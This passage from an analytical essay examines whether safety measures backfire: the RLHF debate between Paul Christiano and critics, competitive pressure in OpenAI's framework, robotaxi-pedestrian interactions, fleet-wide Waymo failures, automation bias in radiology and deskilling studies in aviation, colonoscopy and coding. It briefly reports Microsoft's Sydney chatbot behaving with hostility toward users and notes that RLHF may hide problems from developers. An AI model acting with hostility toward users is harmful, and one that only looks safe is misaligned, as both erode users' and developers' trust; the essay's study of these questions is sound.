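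OpenAI's safety framework also shows a sign of competitive pressure. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new line in the framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". A company that acts on this policy will relax its requirements when its rivals do, even if its own system has not become safer.

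### The dispute over training on human feedback

The best-known argument that safety work can backfire concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI helped to develop the method as a first step towards making AI do what people want. It also made chatbots reliable enough to sell. Trammell suggests that this reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Most critics argue instead that the method attracted money and competitors to AI and so brought dangerous systems closer.

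Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems before they have implemented basic solutions. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took little interest in how such training might eventually fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients as RLHF. It is also easier to convince people that RLHF has a flaw once someone has built it and can demonstrate the flaw.

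Christiano responds to the concern about speeding up AI by saying that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so they probably account for little of its progress. He argues that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that imitation learning, in which a model copies good human-written examples, works nearly as well. He adds that withholding RLHF might even be harmful, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. His rough guess is that his own work at OpenAI, including early work on language models, brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

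Another objection, closer to risk compensation, is that RLHF hides problems and gives developers a false sense of security. Christiano answers that without RLHF, developers would hide the same problems with cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper ones. That is a reasonable defense of RLHF, but it implies that developers will use whatever makes a model look safe enough to release.

The most detailed criticism came from a reader named Oliver in the comments on Christiano's post, written soon after ChatGPT's success. Oliver thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to the chat format, the easy public access and people's ignorance of how good language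 models had already become.

Christiano and Oliver turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. Oliver put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano found believable. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI closer by 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards building very capable systems. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, while Christiano attributed far less to it.

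The evidence on that last point is inconclusive. OpenAI had released two versions of its model, one trained on examples that people had written or rated highly and one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest improvement from RLHF, though another reader noted that the two versions may also have had different training data. Oliver pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile behaviour seemed to make it commercially unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, the example supports Oliver, because companies that fear public embarrassment care more about a chatbot's worst answers than its average ones.

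Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that developing something sooner and in a different way has real effects, and that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. Both points are right, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much RLHF had reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Without that number, we can't calculate an offset share, even if we accept one side's estimate of the weeks lost.

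### Which safety work is least likely to backfire?

In Trammell's model, it is better to work on systems that developers will deploy anyway, because making these safer reduces risk directly. Work that mainly helps with much more capable systems, which developers are holding back out of fear, gives them a reason to deploy those systems. However, companies already do a lot of safety work on the models they are about to release, so an outsider's contribution may only replace work they would have done themselves. Safety work is also more likely to reduce risk if developers are slow to respond to it, or if the improvement is too large for them to offset with more dangerous deployments before they reach their limit.

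Evaluations that reveal how dangerous a system is can reduce risk even though they don't make the system itself safer. If tests corrected the overconfidence of the developer described earlier, its chance of survival would rise from 15 to 41 percent with no new safety method. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a real example of tests stopping a release. Trammell's critic adds that much technical safety research works partly like this, because it gives developers a shared picture of the danger. That makes a company with an unusually low estimate of the risk less likely to press ahead alone. But tests that find less danger than a developer feared will encourage it to go further.

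Binding limits on capability prevent compensation more directly. In Trammell's model, if a rule holds *C* at 1 while *S* rises from 2 to 10, the chance of survival rises from 61 to 90 percent instead of falling to 41. Competing companies have reason to want such rules, since a company that slows down alone falls behind. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise as confidence in safety grows, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The speed of that rise matters, because in Trammell's model the chance of survival never improves if the limit on *C* increases in proportion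 to *S*.

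## What happens when machines and people act on each other?

If half the cars in a city drive themselves, its crash rate need not lie halfway between that of a city with only human drivers and that of a city with only robotaxis. Many crashes involve two vehicles, and the risk depends on how each responds to the other. Let *a* be the share of traffic that drives itself, and suppose that vehicles meet at random. The rate of crashes between vehicles is then

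> ***a*² × *MM* + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *MH* + (1 − *a*)² × *HH***

where *MM* is the risk when two machines meet, *MH* the risk when a machine meets a human driver, and *HH* the risk when two human drivers meet. Say that *HH* is 1 and *MM* is 0.1, so the average of the two cities is 0.55. If people misread the machines and *MH* is 0.9, a city with half of each has a rate of 0.73. If the machines avoid most human mistakes and *MH* is 0.2, the rate is 0.38. Knowing how safe each kind of driver is among its own kind doesn't tell us which of these to expect.

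Robotaxis are still a small part of traffic, so their published crash rates mostly reflect encounters with human drivers. Those rates already include people's reactions to the cars, at least when those reactions lead to a collision with a robotaxi. But people may react differently once they learn how the cars behave.

### Will pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis?

Adam Millard-Ball, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed one such reaction with game theory. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined city centres in 2050 gridlocked by self-driving cars. The argument treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver would each like to go first, but if both go, the pedestrian gets hurt. A pedestrian who weighs this up steps out when

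> **value of the time saved > chance that the car doesn't stop × cost of being hit**

With a human driver, the chance on the right is large enough to make most people wait. Millard-Ball explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that a self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. The pedestrian therefore goes first, and the car loses time at every busy crossing. Millard-Ball thought this might slow the adoption of self-driving cars but also make cities better places to walk.

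In this model, the pedestrians' boldness delays passengers but need not cause more injuries. If the cars fail to stop a tenth as often as human drivers, people would have to step out more than ten times as often before injuries increased. The danger is greater when somebody misjudges which car will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the argument requires pedestrians to recognise self-driving cars. That is easy with today's Waymos, which have prominent sensors and an empty driver's seat, but might be hard with a privately owned car that has somebody behind the wheel.

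Experiments on pedestrians have had mixed results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises several, including a virtual-reality study in Versailles by Dommes and colleagues with 30 younger and 30 older people. Participants hesitated in front of self-driving cars, starting later and taking longer to cross, the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. But when a self-driving car gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars approached in the far lane, they accepted shorter gaps. The self-driving car's caution may therefore lead a pedestrian into the path of a human driver. Any injury would then be missing from the self-driving car's record, because that car was not in the collision.

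In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers, and thought it less dangerous. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than behavior in a simulator, but the people in Versailles may have hesitated because the cars were new to them. If so, hesitation should fade with experience, and we could learn little from the Versailles result about a city where robotaxis have been common for years.

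The evidence from real streets is mostly individual incidents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, Christopher White, head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, says that Waymos pull into bike lanes "all the time" to let passengers in and out. One cyclist is suing the company after a passenger opened a door into them. According to White, Waymo told campaigners that expecting its cars to respect bike lanes was "too high a bar", because customers expect to get out there. Human taxi drivers also stop in bike lanes, and nobody has published a comparison of how often each does it.

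Waymo has made its cars less timid. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company said it wanted them to be "confidently assertive". This makes sense in Millard-Ball's game, because pedestrians have less reason to step out if the car might not give way. But it also makes the cars somewhat less predictable, and so less safe to step in front of. People who learned to trust the old behaviour may take a while to notice the change.

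### The drivers behind

Rear-end collisions are the most common complaint about how human drivers cope with robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was stationary at a stop sign or traffic light.

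Waymos can be the struck car in most of their rear-end crashes and still be struck less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. Suppose that over some distance human drivers hit another car from behind 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. Over the same distance, Waymos would hit another car 9 times and be hit 60 times, so they would be the struck car in 87 percent of their rear-end crashes. That share is high mainly because Waymos so rarely hit the car ahead.

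There may be exceptions in particular places. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) sorts the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types. According to ScienceBlog, Waymo's cars had lower crash rates than human drivers for most types, but in Phoenix other vehicles rear-ended them slightly more often than they rear-ended human drivers.

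Abrupt braking could still cause some of these crashes. Jang looked for signs of it by checking whether the self-driving car was stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65 percent of the self-driving cars were stationary, compared with 6 percent of human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, the figures were 52 percent for self-driving cars and 65 percent for human-driven ones. Jang takes the lower figure as a sign that the self-driving cars' driving style doesn't attract rear-end crashes. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so the test could easily miss abrupt braking. The lower rate per mile is better evidence against a large effect.

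Robotaxis may also make the drivers behind them safer. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) reports that 33 to 49 percent of human drivers were speeding, depending on the type of road, in more than a million observations on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. On a street with one lane each way, a robotaxi that keeps to the limit forces everyone behind it to do the same. Streetsblog's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) welcomes this effect and mocks The New York Times for listing it as a drawback.

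Even a small effect of this kind could matter, because it applies to everyone else's miles. In Nilsson's power model of road safety, injury crashes vary with the square of average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power, so if traffic slows by 1 percent, injury crashes fall by about 2 percent and fatal crashes by about 4 percent. The other drivers in the earlier invented city cover a billion miles and cause some 1,000 injuries. Slowing them by 1 percent would prevent about 20 injuries, half as many as the forecaster expected the robotaxis' own safety to prevent. However, there seems to be no published measurement of whether robotaxis slow the traffic behind them, and impatient drivers who overtake could cancel some of the benefit.

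### When a person and a machine decide together

In medicine, a person and a machine often work on the same decision. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with software can correct the software's mistakes and use its output to correct their own. For the pair to do better than either alone, the radiologist has to recognise when the software is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a wrong output on a case one would have judged correctly alone.

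Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, and gave them a suggestion for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

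| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two, since 70 percent of the 40 suggestions were right. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 percent. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than that, because they rejected some good advice and accepted most of the bad, and the very experienced ones scored only slightly above 70 percent. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without advice, and some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Real screening software is also wrong much less often. If the inexperienced group reacted the same way to software that was right 95 percent of the time, they would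 score 77 percent, but they would still accept four out of five of its errors.

A newer trial, Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), suggests that training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem. It randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored about 73 percent, and the other scored about 85 percent. The trial was small and didn't involve real patients.

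Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse. The losses appeared when the task was to make a decision, and combinations did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as text.

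This pattern makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the software's mistakes. It also implies that as AI improves, more human supervisors will make results less accurate instead of more. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so the average is out of date even if the pattern holds.

The same analysis found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, so its results don't show that such combinations usually raise total harm. In most hospitals, the alternative to the software is radiologists working without it, though whether a hospital could do still better by leaving the radiologist out is also an important question.

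### A trial of the whole workflow

A Swedish trial called MASAI made that comparison by randomising 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme. Its final results appear in Gommers and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

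With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and they found 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. To learn whether the new workflow missed dangerous tumours, the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

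That is 12 percent lower, but AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers goes too far. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cases, and counts of that size commonly differ by 13 or so through chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI workflow was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and it succeeded. Some of the more dangerous kinds of interval cancer fell further. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16 percent fewer invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21 percent fewer large tumours. These results are encouraging but rest on even smaller counts.

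An earlier MASAI paper by Hernström and colleagues (2025) counted 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it. Radiologists therefore found 76 more with AI, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Many of the other 65 would perhaps have surfaced later, and treating those early may save lives. Some might never have harmed the patient, and treating those does harm. As with polyps, only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

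MASAI doesn't refute the experiments on automation bias. Some of its radiologists may well have accepted wrong scores, but the total includes any cancers they missed as a result, as well as those they caught because the software had pointed them out. The software also decided which scans got a second reader. Testing the software and the radiologists separately would not have been enough to predict the outcome. The trial compared the two working together, as they would in hospitals, with the system they would replace. It didn't test how well the radiologists would read without the software afterwards.

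### When a whole fleet fails at once

Robotaxis run the same software and share the same support staff, so one cause can stop hundreds of them together, whereas human drivers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo told Bloomberg (*Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker first. The cars got through 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested help at once that the replies came late and cars stood waiting in the road.

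*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed with state regulators, gives the most detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96 percent of these stoppages the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 in which somebody had to move it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars.

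One of the stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another was in the way at the substation fire, and a third fully blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a different fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, emergency operators took 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58 percent. The city acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut, and the filing doesn't record what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

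A failure rate per mile does not show most of this. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars in which each car has a 1 percent chance of stalling on any day. Cars in the first fleet stall independently, while a shared fault stops every car in the second on the same 1 percent of days. The city's crews can clear 20 stalled cars a day, and any beyond that block the road for hours.

| | Cars stall independently | All cars stall together |
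|---|---|---|
| Average stalls per year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Days with more than 20 stalls | About one every two years | 3 or 4 a year |
| Stalls per year that crews can't clear | About 1 | About 3,580 |

The first fleet has about 10 stalls on a typical day and hardly ever more than 20, so the crews nearly always keep up. The second has none on most days, so the crews sit idle. On a bad day it has 1,000, and the crews clear 20 and leave 980. The two fleets would be equally harmful if each stall did the same harm regardless of how many others there were. The second does more harm only because there is a limit on how many stalls the city can clear.

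San Francisco was far from this extreme, because most of its stalled cars recovered. But a power cut or an earthquake that stops the cars also brings in more emergency calls, so crews would be busier than the example assumes. SFMTA therefore wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. Waymo can reduce the danger by employing more remote workers or making cars less dependent on them, but at a public hearing it declined to say how many it employs per car.

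### One fault in every car

Shared software can also spread a mistake in judgement. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces a series of violations to a software release deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then drive on because the software wrongly determined that it was blocking the bus. All 3,067 cars in the driverless fleet had the fault.

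Waymo found the cause in October and updated every car between November 5 and 17. This speed is an advantage of shared software, since no city could retrain 3,000 human drivers in twelve days. But the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations and schools in Austin documented 19, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

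At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives federal crash investigators' preliminary findings on a case in Austin that January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. The car had behaved correctly until a person overruled it, so a software update that dealt only with the original fault could not have prevented this.

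Five human drivers passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put violations by drivers nationwide at about 39.3 million, so Waymo's rate may be no worse than average. Nobody has reported a collision from the fault that led to the recall. But the average doesn't reflect that a fault of this kind appears in every city on the same day. The first sign of a more dangerous fault could be several injuries instead of several citations.

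Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency services outside the power cut. In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare exceptions and summoned the companies to explain their solutions by the end of the month. The letter names no company and gives no rate, so it can't show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles more often than human drivers do. But firefighters may have to reach a call centre before they can move an empty car, whereas a human driver can usually respond to a shout.

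The safest response to a shared fault is often to take the cars off the road until engineers have fixed it. After a separate problem in 2026, Waymo tightened the limits on the weather its whole fleet may drive in while it worked on a permanent fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. This prevents the cars from failing together in bad weather, but it also makes the whole fleet unavailable at once, and some passengers will have to drive themselves.

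## Do people lose skills they need when the machine is absent?

A passenger who has to drive when the robotaxis are unavailable may be out of practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) describes the general problem, mainly in industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which are mostly routine. Operators then watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than the routine work required, but they have had less practice.

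Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of the time had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable machines might need the most expensive training, because they would hardly ever practise taking over.

*Deskilling* is a decline in how well people perform without a machine after a period of using one. The harm it causes when the machine is absent is the last term of the accounting identity. To estimate that harm, we need to know how much worse people get and how often they have to work without the machine.

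### Pilots

Airline pilots have relied on autopilots for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the automation flew seemed to retain these thinking skills better.

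Pilots' hand-flying skills can also fade. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew a manual approach less precisely. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so the differences could partly reflect which pilots fly which routes and aircraft.

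Regulators took the problem seriously after several accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, the crew did not regain control, and all 228 people aboard died. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and later that year it required simulator training in stall recovery.

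Over the same decades, flying became much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation contributed to this improvement, along with better engines, collision warnings and training, so we can't use the trend to work out how many accidents faded skills have caused. But it shows that any such accidents were few compared with those that all the changes together prevented.

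### Did Polish doctors get worse at finding polyps?

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial. The clinics switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

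The researchers compared only procedures done without the software. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between about 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so they can hardly have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when software was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when the software is absent.

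But the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who sees factors like this as a reason not to blame the software alone. Hurried doctors find fewer polyps, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

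The mix of patients also changed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the records gave no reason for the examination in 37 percent of cases, so the adjustment could have missed other differences.

When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the old rate of 28.4 percent. If the software helps and the doctors had only become worse at working without it, this figure should have been above 28.4. They may also have searched less carefully with the software on. Or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may not have lost any skill. The gap between 25.3 and 28.4 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill.

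About two thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. The women's rate had started unusually high, and such rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing else changes. In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a definitive result.

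### Why did Norwegian doctors not get worse?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients at first, 31.5 percent with the software and 30.0 percent after losing it.

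The seven inexperienced doctors' rate improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the software. It was still 36.3 percent afterwards, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed few examinations in that phase. Accounting for which doctor performed each examination removed nearly all the apparent gain. The six experienced doctors' rate hardly changed across the phases.

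*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) describes a Japanese study closer in design to the Polish one. A hospital installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at the start kept improving even without the software.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced | 53, no novices |
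| When they worked unaided | On some days, while using the software on others | After the software had gone | In some rooms, while using the software in others |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after | 2,356 over three years |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judged by eye | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline over time |
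| Change in points that chance allows | −10.5 to −1.6 | Roughly −4 to +2 | Not given |

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, who best match the Polish ones, the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 5 points. The Polish estimate of 6 points is just outside that range, but a loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies.

The study had less statistical power for the inexperienced doctors than Pedersen and colleagues intended. They had planned for 688 procedures per phase to detect a 5-point change, but these doctors performed only 476 in the last phase, and three of them did 25 or fewer. An average of 17 months also passed between their first and last phases. Beginners normally improve over that much time, and this improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

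The studies also measured different kinds of absence. The Polish doctors still used the software on other days, like doctors in a hospital that has it in only some rooms or loses it for an afternoon. The Norwegian study is closer to what happens when a hospital cancels its subscription. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the software is gone, which would explain why the results differ.

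Another possibility is that the Polish doctors missed mainly small adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed in Poland (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though there were too few to rule out a substantial drop in detection. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. Such a decline would also matter less, since small adenomas are the least likely to become cancer.

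The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a large effect, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without the software. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with it, notes that the study covered a single hospital and that its research team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years. The studies suggest that a loss of 6 points is probably not typical, but a smaller one is quite possible.

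### Skills that people never learn

A beginner who always has help may never acquire the skill, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". A before-and-after study can't detect this, because nobody gets worse. Researchers have to compare people who learned with the machine and people who learned without it.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software and three who had learned without it at a centre in Poland. Each had performed at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors who had learned with the software found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The software-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel.

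These percentages are less precise than a study of 6,000 patients would suggest, because it compares only three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so a 5-point gap could easily come from which doctors were in each group. The result is still a reason not to assume that learning with AI is harmful. The software's frequent false alarms may even help, because trainees have to look closely at the bowel wall to decide whether each alert is right.

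A chatbot that gives complete answers leaves the learner much less to do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone.

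That gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the chatbot helped weaker participants pass this filter. A second experiment used a test beforehand instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71 percent for people who had used the chatbot and 77 percent for those who hadn't. In a third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. People who had used the chatbot also skipped more questions in all three experiments, though in the second the difference could be due to chance.

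In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they had done about equally well on the first test.

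These results don't show a lasting loss of ability. The sessions took about 15 minutes, the researchers tested people immediately, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. Part of the gap is presumably because the chatbot users had practiced less. The rest may be a drop in effort, which Budzyń and colleagues also suspect in the Polish doctors. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect would last for hours or days, or build up with regular use.

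Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people on a skill they were learning for work. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, a 35-minute task using Trio, a programming library none of them knew. One group had an AI assistant that could write the code on request, and the other did not. On a quiz without AI afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. News reports often describe this as "17 percent lower", but it is 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower than the other group's score. The assistant also did not make the programmers significantly faster on average.

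Here too, the result depended on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The assistant particularly hurt debugging skills, which programmers need to find mistakes in AI-written code, so programmers who lack them are at a disadvantage even when the AI is available.

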